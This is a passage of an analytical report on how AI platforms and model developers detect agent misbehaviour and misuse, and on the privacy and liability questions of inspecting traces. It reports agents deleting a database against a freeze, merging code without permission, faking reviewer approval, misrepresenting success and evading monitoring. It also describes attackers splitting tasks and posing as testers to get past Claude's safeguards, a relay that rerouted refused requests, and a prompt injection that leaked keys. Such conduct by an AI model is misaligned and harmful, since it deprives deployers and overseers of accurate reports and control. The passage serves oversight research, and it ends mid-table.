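OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly monitoring their own employees. The case for using platforms to detect dangerous behaviour depends on companies that run agents for other people, often with other companies' models, and there is much less evidence from those companies.

One of the best-known public failures, which Airia also recounts, occurred in July 2025 at Replit, a service on which customers build and run apps with an AI agent. A customer declared a freeze on all changes. The agent acknowledged the freeze, then ran a command that deleted a database. Replit did not stop the command, although it was running the agent and had the customer's instruction in the conversation.

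On its product pages, Airia says its check, which compares an agent's next action with the user's goal, would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. This may well be true, but Airia reports no test of it. Airia also gives an example of harm inside a company, in which a purchasing agent submits a $4.2 million order that it should only have drafted for review. Airia calls the example a composite, so it isn't a record of any particular event.

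The table separates what each source documents from what a buyer would still want to know.

| Source | Whose agents | What it documents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarre, on OpenAI's monitor | OpenAI employees' | About 1,000 moderate alerts, many from tests | How many real problems the monitor missed |
| Anthropic, on auto mode | Anthropic employees' | Three blocked actions | How many other blocks prevented harm |
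| Google's overview of Agent Anomaly Detection | Customers' | How the service looks for unusual sessions | Detection and error rates |
| Airia, on its own checks | Customers' | Incidents at other companies that it says it would have stopped | Any catch in a customer's run |

Platforms may be catching dangerous behaviour without reporting it publicly. A customer whose agent nearly emailed out its database may not want the platform to disclose the incident, even anonymously. Publishing a count of near misses could also hurt a platform's sales, because it would show how often the product misbehaved.

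To make its monitoring results credible, a platform could publish how many runs it monitored, how many alerts were real and how many of those incidents it stopped in time. It should also publish how many problems it learned about in other ways, such as from a customer's complaint or a call from a bank. Without that figure, a platform whose monitor missed problems would publish much the same report as one whose agents behaved well.

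### Harm that nobody counted

The number of incidents found depends heavily on what the person counting looks for. Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for Transluce, a research organisation that makes a tool for analysing agent traces. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without permission, or falsely said that a reviewing agent had approved it. One said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert.

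OpenAI's 1,000 alerts amount to at most about 0.01% of its runs, about 200 times lower than either of Transluce's rates. This gap doesn't show how much OpenAI's monitor missed, because the sessions came from different places and a false claim of success might not count as a moderate alert at OpenAI. A customer who hears that a platform found problems in one run out of 10,000 learns little unless the platform also says what it counts as a problem.

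Finding out what a monitor misses requires reading many unflagged runs. If it misses something harmful in one of every 10,000 runs, a reviewer picking unflagged runs at random would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. OpenAI's October account lists audits of current traffic among its checks on the monitors, along with tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. The tests require less reading than the audits because the tester already knows where the harm is. They measure how well a monitor finds kinds of harm that somebody has already seen or thought of.

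The missing cases are probably also skewed towards harm that is hard to notice. If an agent deletes a live database, its user will notice. If it copies a customer list to the wrong place, everything may keep working normally, and the deployer may not find out until months later, when customers start to receive fraudulent emails. By then the platform may have deleted the trace. A model that successfully hid a goal of its own would leave even less evidence, so the absence of any top-severity case at OpenAI could mean either that there were none or that the monitor missed one.

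Privacy choices also hide some cases. For example, Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions under manual approval and auto mode covered only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Companies with the most sensitive data are presumably among the least likely to agree.

Companies have also found incidents that they did not disclose at the time. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary framework for investigating and disclosing such behaviour, and came with six reports covering the previous six months. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The breach may have prompted them to look. Either way, a count of public incidents in June would have been much lower than one in August, with no change in what the agents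 had done before then.

These records help least with deliberate misuse. In November, *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* (Waqas, 2026) reported that an engineer at Railway had admitted testing AI agents on Primcloud, a competitor. Primcloud's founder says that the agents looked for customer secrets and scanned its network, although no data were lost. The details came from the engineer and Primcloud. OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal figures can't be used to estimate how often a runtime operator would notice such misuse, because they cover employees doing their jobs, hardly any of whom would have been trying to steal from outsiders.

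## What have model developers caught from their side?

A thief who runs an agent on a private machine won't report the misuse, but if the agent uses a commercial model, its requests still reach the company that serves the model, usually the developer. Most public evidence of deliberate misuse of agents comes from developers that have examined this traffic. That evidence includes hardly any of the accidents and overeager actions that make up most of runtime operators' accounts.

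### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

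The attackers had built their own orchestration software around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the software divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked. It gave each job to a Claude subagent, tracked each attack's progress, and used the results from many sessions to choose the next request. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

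Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several operations a second, so the figure is only a rough measure of who did what. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours going through a victim's database and sorting the contents by value, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. People also decided when to move from scouting to breaking in. Claude invented some of its successes, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as discoveries, so the attackers had to check its claims.

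Anthropic's only explanation of how it noticed the campaign is that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". It then spent ten days working out how far the campaign extended, banning accounts as it found them, notifying victims and coordinating with the authorities. It doesn't say when the campaign started, so outsiders can't calculate how long the attackers went undetected. The attackers had enough time to get into several networks, where banning their accounts would not remove them, and there were signs that they had handed their access to other teams.

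This group didn't use a hosting platform, so no hosting platform could have caught it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group ran Claude Code on a Linux machine with security-testing tools. Anthropic received the individual jobs, but the overall plan was in the attackers' own software.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and recorded 13,873 matches.

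Of these 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. The researchers chose them from a larger number of banned accounts because they had enough detail about them, so the percentage may not hold for the rest. Far fewer accounts used Claude once they were inside a victim's network. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines, and these had an average risk score of 56 out of 100, compared with 47 for all 832.

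If most misuse really is preparation, developers have a chance to detect attacks while attackers are still writing them, before a target company's security staff can see anything. But the figures could also reflect what Anthropic finds easiest to detect. Malware is fairly recognisable as text, whereas logging in to a server with a stolen password looks much like routine administration.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise.

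The espionage group received the maximum score of 100, yet it used only 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk ones. It stood out because its software chained techniques with little human help, and the catalogue had no category for this. A developer that only counted suspicious techniques would have missed how dangerous the group was. Path policies are meant to fix the same weakness inside a company.

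Four in five of the accounts misused Claude Code, for which Anthropic supplies both the software and the model. The study is therefore mainly evidence about a developer monitoring its own product. It is much weaker evidence of how well Anthropic can detect a criminal who uses its model through another company's platform, where Anthropic may know only the platform's account.

### Three cases from 2026

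Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and unauthorised distillation.

Some of the hackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless it is paid. They broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A technology company lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted victims and the authorities, but it doesn't say how it first noticed the group.

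In the second case, a weapons cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It assigned coding, research and code review to three separate copies of Claude, and split the work across sessions so that none revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but let others through, and the company identified the cell during its own investigations into suspected weapons development. Before the ban, the cell had test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and companies, but the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

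The other case involved a hostile platform. It began in May, when a classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute, though it doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm.

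The request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised their location and used a service that didn't store the content of requests. The platform's developers also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay network, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic also informed governments and the other AI companies affected.

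Here the company running the software between the scientists and the model was itself evading the safeguards, so making it responsible for monitoring would have achieved nothing. Anthropic could block the request, but it couldn't stop the platform from sending it to another developer's model.

Few of the cases allow even a rough estimate of how long detection took. In one that does, a team of freelancers in Russia used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They began in mid-May, and Anthropic's account covers disruptions up to August, so the ban must have come within about three and a half months. By then the team had loaded code onto real circuit boards.

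### How developers link accounts

A large developer serves many customers and many runtimes at once, so it can find connections that no single platform could. The largest examples involve distillation. The harm there is the copying of a model, and no agent attacks anyone, but the people responsible hide in much the same way as a thief might. By Anthropic's account, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If every account carried an equal share, each one sent about

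$$\frac{300{,}000}{5{,}380} \approx 56$$

requests in ten days, or fewer than six a day. Many ordinary users send more than that, so the number of requests from any one account would have revealed nothing.

Anthropic looks for shared metadata and irregular activity across accounts, then tries to attribute the accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all of them together. In a surveillance case, shared infrastructure led it to a second group of accounts belonging to the same operator. Repeated patterns in requests can also help link accounts. A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, but his program always asked Claude for fake news in the same batches, including 15 headlines at a time.

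Resellers make it harder to tell who is using an account. Anthropic attributes two large pools of fraudulent accounts to Alibaba, and says some of the accounts also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Requests from one account may therefore come from different companies, and two accounts may belong to the same person. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

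Mistaken links could also harm innocent customers. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the drone developers, who had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Banning all nine seems reasonable if the same people held them, but much less so if one belonged to an unrelated programmer who happened to rent the same server.

Even a correct set of links covers only one developer's models. One app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Other companies' models suggested replies for paid human workers and edited the profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed that the studio advertised the service as fully human. The studio's own software connected these parts, so only the studio, which was committing the fraud, could see the whole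 operation as it ran.

Developers can partly make up for this by exchanging information, though this depends on companies choosing to share it. A tip from OpenAI about a returning offender led Anthropic to an operation producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had also recognised one of its own earlier cases in an Anthropic report.

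### OpenAI's and Google's reports

OpenAI's 2026 reports describe more scams and propaganda than autonomous hacking. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes February bans on accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. In August, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

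In an October case, a developer learned about an operation that it had barely helped to carry out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The group mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports on the operation for a superior, and OpenAI saw little use of its models to write propaganda. An email provider or social network would have seen the published material without this explanation of who was behind it. But operators have reasons to exaggerate their achievements to a superior, so the reports aren't fully reliable.

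*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The attempt began no later than the first week of July. Earlier in the year, Google published a tracker of similar attacks, according to Anthropic.

### Who noticed first?

Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, calls AI laboratories "unlikely intelligence agencies". As with intelligence agencies, outsiders mostly hear about the operations that a laboratory found and chose to reveal. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases and doesn't consider them typical. It gives no total for the misuse it investigated or for attacks that others later traced to Claude.

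In one search described in the report, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This comes closer to a count, but it includes only what the search could detect and covers a single kind of misuse.

Several leads came from outside the company that banned the accounts, or may have done:

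| Case | What is known about the first lead |
|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude Code, 2025 | Anthropic's own detection |
| Chikungunya grant application | Anthropic's classifier |
| Russian propaganda on a Central African radio station | A tip to Anthropic from investigators who track the Wagner Group |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | A tip to Anthropic from OpenAI |
| Russian hackers targeting hotel guests | Microsoft described the method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report; who noticed first is unclear |
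| Phishing groups using ChatGPT, 2025 | Proofpoint and Volexity, two security firms, had reported on overlapping groups; who noticed first is unclear |

Outside tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence cases in its September report. Anthropic doesn't explain what first alerted it to the main hacking groups, so a similar share can't be calculated for them.

Security firms have evidence that a developer lacks. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) notes that an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The recipients and their email providers could see those messages regardless of which model wrote them. Victims can also report what happened, as Primcloud did about the agents a Railway engineer had run against it.

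Customers are better placed than the model developer to detect the use of stolen keys. In one break-in, the ShinyHunters affiliates took a victim's key for an AI service and used it for further attacks for about three weeks, with their requests appearing under the victim's account. A lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. To Anthropic, such traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer, but the customer can compare its bill with its runtime's logs. If the runtime made 10,000 model calls in a day and the bill lists 25,000, someone else is using the key.

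Anthropic also describes a group that planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then exposed the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The incident began as a prompt injection against an honest runtime operator and became deliberate misuse by the attackers. The vendor was best placed to notice the injection because its system released the keys. Once the attackers used the keys elsewhere, the AI providers could see more than the vendor.

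The published cases show that when attackers run their own software and rent a commercial model, the developer is often the only AI company able to notice the misuse, and sometimes it does. There is no comparable evidence about criminals who sign up to an honest platform, which would probably know more about them than the developer does. Developers have published far more cases than platforms have, but this doesn't establish that they catch a larger share of misuse.

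A developer also can't see what happens once its model is no longer involved. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban didn't affect the finished system, which runs on the service's own machines with a local model.

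## How much of a customer's agent activity may an operator inspect?

Developers found these operations by searching traffic that also includes the work of honest customers. A platform would have to search its customers' traces to do the same, and even the trace of an agent preparing a quarterly report is sensitive. It contains the analyst's instructions, the customer rows that the query returned, the script's source code, the text of the email and any passwords in files the agent opened.

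Some of this material belongs to people who never agreed to the platform's terms. If the agent searches the analyst's inbox for the accountants' address, it may read messages from colleagues, customers and the analyst's doctor. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across the apps a user connects, so a single trace could mix work documents with family messages.

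Some customers aren't free to agree to inspection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, which only certain people may see. Microsoft has acknowledged that some customers may not have the right to let it store and read their prompts.

### What the contracts allow

Abuse monitoring means checking customers' inputs and outputs for violations of the provider's rules. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider stores neither after it has returned the response. A provider can still monitor for abuse under ZDR, because software can check a request while serving it and then discard it.

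The table compares five companies' terms in 2026. It draws on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and documentation from Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Provider | Default | Opt-outs for some customers | Exceptions for capable models or serious risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Automated checks, normally with no access for staff | ZDR on request for OpenAI's models | Keeps all Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and staff may read what software flags |
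| Google Cloud | May keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, and staff may read them | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt | Logs everything sent to or from Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and several GPT models for up to 30 days |
| Microsoft Foundry | Automated review, with human review of flagged samples if necessary | No storage or human reading, but automated review may continue | Anthropic's rules apply to Claude |
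| OpenAI | Keeps abuse logs, which may include content, for up to 30 days | No customer content in the logs, with rare exceptions | Can withdraw the opt-out for a particular customer and model, after giving notice |
| Anthropic | Doesn't keep content by default, though some features store it | ZDR | Keeps all Fable and Mythos content for 30 days |

Anthropic introduced its exception in June with Claude Fable 5, saying it needed stored data to detect misuse spread across sessions and accounts. At first, customers could use the model on Amazon Bedrock only if they let Amazon share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, whose staff might read them. Securosis complained that Amazon had turned from a neutral broker into a "passthrough". AWS now stores the data itself and doesn't share them with Anthropic. Google Cloud still tells customers on its page that they must share Fable 5 data with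 Anthropic, but Anthropic says on its own page that the data stay with the cloud provider.

By September, Anthropic had announced a system that would let customers hold the data themselves. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default, including for Fable 5.2, which came out in November, so CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Eligible customers can have zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal applications until the new system is ready. On Bedrock, this exception ends on 31 December.

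OpenAI can override its opt-outs in two ways. Under "Private Retention", it keeps encrypted logs that only software examines, unless the law requires a person to read them. Under "Safety Retention", which it reserves for severe risks, staff may read whatever its classifiers flag.

These terms mostly concern calls to a model. Hosted runtimes are harder to reconcile with ZDR, because an agent that works for hours has to keep its history somewhere. Anthropic excludes the hosted version of Claude Managed Agents from ZDR, but not the version that customers host themselves, because transcripts in the hosted version persist until the customer deletes them. OpenAI's hosted agents interface is also ineligible. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, its Deep Research agent stores sessions for seven days and customers can't switch this off. Microsoft's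 new Copilot harness is still in preview. For previews of its AI services, Microsoft lets staff review data that triggered its automated systems, unless a product's own terms rule this out.

A company with strict privacy requirements has a good reason to run its agents itself, and no platform operator will then see their traces. Companies that use a hosted runtime let it store transcripts, mainly so that they can resume or review a session. Permission to store transcripts doesn't by itself entitle the operator to search them for misuse.

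### American communications law

In the United States, the Wiretap Act forbids intercepting the contents of communications in transit, and the Stored Communications Act covers messages and files in storage. Congress wrote these laws for telephones and early email, and it isn't settled how they apply to agent platforms.

Several exceptions would probably allow a platform to search its own customers' traces. The Wiretap Act lets someone record a communication if they are a party to it or have one party's consent, unless they mean to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The platform is arguably a party because it receives the analyst's instructions, and the deployer can consent in its contract. A provider may also intercept communications when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting its own rights or property. The Stored Communications Act doesn't penalise a provider for looking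 at what is stored on its own service.

Courts have read some of these exceptions narrowly. In 2013, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit over Google's scanning of Gmail for advertising, because the exception for a provider's ordinary course of business didn't cover it. A platform that scans for stolen customer tables has a better argument, since it is protecting its service. If it used the same scan for product research, it might lose that legal protection.

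State law can also be stricter. For some communications, California requires consent from everyone involved, and the people writing to the analyst have not consented. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge let callers proceed with a lawsuit against Google over AI software that processed their calls to other companies' customer service lines. At that stage, it was enough that Google was able to use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had.

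Federal law restricts disclosure more than it restricts inspection. If the Stored Communications Act applies, a platform that serves the public can't normally give others the contents of a customer's communications without consent. Exceptions cover emergencies that threaten life and the protection of the provider's own rights or property. The provider may also give police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but a platform that searches for crimes would struggle to show that its discoveries were inadvertent. A platform that noticed a customer stealing another company's data could close the account, but sending the victim the trace would carry more legal risk.

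### Is the operator a processor or a controller?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. In the quarterly-report task, the deployer is the controller of the data in its customer table, and the platform is normally the processor.

Searching traces for misuse can turn the platform from a processor into a controller. The platform is still a processor if the deployer asked for the search to protect its own data. But if the platform searches traces to enforce its own rules, possibly against the deployer, it has chosen the purpose itself. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. This can apply even if the contract calls the platform a processor, because regulators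 look at who actually makes the decisions.

As a controller, the platform needs its own legal basis. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", and the examples in the GDPR's recitals include fraud prevention and network security. The platform would have to show that the search was necessary and that the interests of the people described in the data didn't outweigh its own. Reading every customer record would be hard to justify if checking the email's recipient would reveal the leak.

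Health data are harder to inspect lawfully, because Article 9 forbids processing them unless a listed condition applies, and a company's legitimate interests aren't among those conditions. A platform hosting agents for a hospital might therefore have a lawful reason to run the agents but no clear one to search their traces for its own purposes.

Data protection authorities have begun to address agents. In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a report stressing that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. The risks it named included unclear controller and processor roles along the supply chain, and purposes so broad that an agent processes more data than it needs. In February, Spain's authority, the AEPD, published guidance for organisations that use agents. Both documents deal mainly with how agents handle personal data, and offer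 platforms much less help on how closely they may monitor agents.

The AI Act doesn't fill this gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act doesn't adequately address agents that carry personal data between a person's private and professional life. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the law on monitoring individual uses of a model as less developed than the technology for doing it.

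### The quarterly report at four levels of inspection

Suppose hidden text on the web page has made the agent email all 40,000 customer records to a stranger. How much of this the platform can detect depends on how much of the run it inspects.

| Level | What the platform examines | What it could detect | What privacy is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Account, times, number of calls, data volumes, servers contacted | Runaway loops, stolen keys used from a new location, accounts acting in step | Working patterns and business relationships |
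| Tool names and arguments | Also the query, web address, script and email | A full export followed by an email to a new address | Business plans, code and correspondence |
| Full trace, read by machine | Also the analyst's request, the returned rows and the web page | The hidden instruction, and the fact that the address came from it | Software processes everyone's data, including outsiders' |
| Human reading | Any of this, for selected runs | Innocent explanations and unfamiliar kinds of harm | A stranger reads confidential material |

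Metadata would reveal little here, because at about 150 bytes a record the attachment would be 6 megabytes, and a report with many charts could easily be that size. Metadata are more useful for finding stolen keys or linking fraudulent accounts, as in the Moonshot case.

A platform that collects only tool names and arguments still collects much of an agent's work. The arguments include the full text of the email and the script, and a query might name a customer who has missed payments. A rule like Cisco's could use this information to flag the export and the email that followed. But like auto mode's classifier, the platform couldn't determine whether the address came from the web page.

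A machine reading the full trace could find the cause even if the web page had been harmless, for instance by comparing the analyst's request for totals with the agent's decision to attach every row. In Pogorelec's example of an agent copying an inventory, metadata would reveal a burst of calls, and the arguments would show each call starting 100 items after the last. Only the full trace would include the user's request for the whole catalogue. The platform could not determine at any of these levels whether the user was entitled to the catalogue.

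A person may recognise an innocent explanation that software misses, and Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. But suppose a platform hosts 10,000 sessions a day, one of which is harmful, and its software flags 1% of them. Even if the harmful session is always flagged, reviewers would also read traces from 99 harmless customer sessions a day, or about 36,000 a year.

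How much an operator should inspect depends on what it is looking for. Checking the arguments of each tool call as the agent makes it is enough to stop many overeager actions, such as deleting a live database, and the operator can discard the arguments afterwards. Prompt injection is a better reason to read the full trace, because the evidence is in the content the agent read. To catch a criminal customer who splits the work across runs or accounts, the operator would have to keep information for longer.

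### Monitors inside the customer's own systems

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to monitor activity over time without holding the content themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which began rolling out in September. Based on OpenAI's announcement and the account of its technical guide in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the version for ZDR customers works roughly as follows:

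1. A classifier flags an interaction, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to storage that the customer controls. The customer must keep them for 30 days.
3. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity but not the content. The customer receives the full alert and can share the evidence if it wants to appeal.

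Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work similarly. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of activity, and flags go directly to the customer's staff.

This works well against hijacked and overeager agents, because the deployer wants to stop them and its staff can judge an alert better than Anthropic's could. This also keeps confidential material with people who already have permission to see it.

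It is a poor defence against a criminal customer, who would receive the evidence. OpenAI could still act on the category and severity, but it would have much less to investigate. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic wouldn't have learned from a "biology, high severity" alert that the work was to take place at a military institute. A thief who controls the storage might also delete the records early, though Convective reports that OpenAI keeps an index, which could reveal that records are missing.

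Separate storage probably also makes it harder to link customers with each other. This matters less for banks and other large companies whose identities the provider has checked than for a platform with thousands of users of its own, any of whom might be the thief.

Customers also have to trust that the monitor does only what the provider promises. An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) considers the design feasible but thinks verifying it is the hard part. Tetali, who works at OpenAI, proposes two techniques in *Improving Safety with Privacy*: confidential computing, in which hardware protects data while a program uses them, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what program is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because the customer has checked the old program,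 and the provider may need to install a new one quickly.

### Keeping less and reading less

Automatic deletion limits what a thief, a curious employee or a court can obtain. But a 30-day window may be too short to detect slow operations. The Russian drone project ran for up to three and a half months, so a monitor that kept records for 30 days would have had less than a third of the work on record at the end. Providers partly solve this by keeping suspicious sessions longer. Anthropic, for example, may keep flagged content for up to two years, even under ZDR. Sessions that the software failed to flag are still deleted on schedule, although an investigator would need those most.

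From December 2027, the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months rather than delete them quickly. An agent that prepares an ordinary quarterly report wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably would.

Aggregate analysis looks for patterns across many customers without examining any one of them closely. In one version, which Google Cloud describes for a specialised cybersecurity model, software turns logs into anonymised shingles (short overlapping fragments) and analyses patterns of use. Simple counts could expose a web page that hijacks many customers' agents, without anyone reading the customers' emails. They would not reveal a single theft by one customer, because protecting individuals' privacy in this way also hides unusual individuals.

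Limiting human review to flagged sessions is already common, but it helps only to the extent that the flags are accurate. In the example above, reviewers don't see 99% of sessions, but nearly all the people whose traces they read have done nothing wrong. A platform could reduce the intrusion by first showing reviewers only the two or three relevant steps, with names and account numbers hidden. It could also ask the customer before opening the rest, unless the customer is the suspect.

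### The objection to routine scanning

Civil libertarians have long objected to searching people without suspicion, as a platform does when it routinely scans every trace for signs of wrongdoing. Police normally need a reason before they search someone's papers. People who know their traces are scanned may avoid lawful but sensitive work, such as using an agent to sort leaked documents for a newspaper. Monitoring can also expand beyond its original purpose. An operator could make a monitor that looks for stolen customer tables look for employees organising a union just by changing its instructions, and governments can demand any records the monitor keeps.

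Defenders of scanning can reply that a platform does more than carry messages. Its software runs the query and sends the email, so it takes part in any harm that follows. Companies already monitor their own systems for leaks, and Anthropic says its business customers wanted help extending that monitoring to agents. The 40,000 people in the customer table also have a right to privacy, and a scan may be the only thing protecting it.

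For agents that a company runs on its own business systems, the reply is convincing if the platform scans for a short, published list of harms and its staff don't routinely read the results. A legal duty to scan would be harder to defend. The US Constitution's limits on searches don't bind a company that scans by choice, but they might if the government required the scanning, and defendants could then challenge the evidence in court.

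The reply is also weaker for personal agents, which may read someone's messages all day. The contracts protect their users less than they protect businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that zero data retention has never covered ChatGPT's consumer plans.

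## Does liability law give operators a reason to watch?

A platform operator that can lawfully inspect its customers' traces may still not want to, because monitoring costs money and false alarms annoy customers. If an agent emails a deployer's customer records to a stranger, most of the loss falls on the deployer and the people in those records. Liability law can give the operator a reason to monitor by making it pay for harm it could have prevented. Whether the law should do so depends partly on who else could have prevented the harm, and at what cost.

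### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of an accident without it, and $L$ the size of the loss.

To apply this formula to a leak, a court has to decide which precautions were worth taking. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a simpler test. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that the court would ask only who was best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", would pay whether or not it had been careless, so it would have a reason to find the right precautions itself. A business could also spread the cost among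 its customers through its prices. A court in Venice used this reasoning in 2003, after a girl fell against a glass wall in a school gym. It held the public authority liable because the authority could best control the risk and could insure against it.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a leak of 40,000 customer records costs $4 million in total, and that each deployer has a 1% chance of one in any year. The expected loss is then $40,000 a year per deployer. Suppose also that any one of three precautions would prevent the leak. The developer could spend $2 million a year training its model to resist hidden instructions, each platform could spend $500,000 a year checking outgoing messages, or each deployer could spend $3,000 a year maintaining a list of approved recipients.

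| Who uses the model | Developer's cost | Operators' cost | Deployers' cost | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deployer on one platform | $2 million | $500,000 | $3,000 | Deployer |
| 1,000 deployers on one platform | $2 million | $500,000 | $3 million | Operator |
| 10,000 deployers on ten platforms | $2 million | $5 million | $30 million | Developer |

The leak is the same in every row, but when one company pays for a precaution once, the cost per customer falls as more customers benefit from it. This is a good argument for making platforms responsible, and it can be an even stronger one for making developers responsible.

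### When precautions have to be combined

A precaution rarely works on its own. For example, the permission checks in coding agents missed most out-of-scope actions until someone stated the scope.

The platform with 1,000 deployers has expected losses of $40 million a year. In this version of the example, the operator's check alone prevents only 30% of leaks, because it can't distinguish an accountant from a stranger. The deployers' lists alone prevent 20%, because agents sometimes ignore them. Together, the check and the lists prevent 90%.

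| Precautions | Their cost | Remaining losses | Total |
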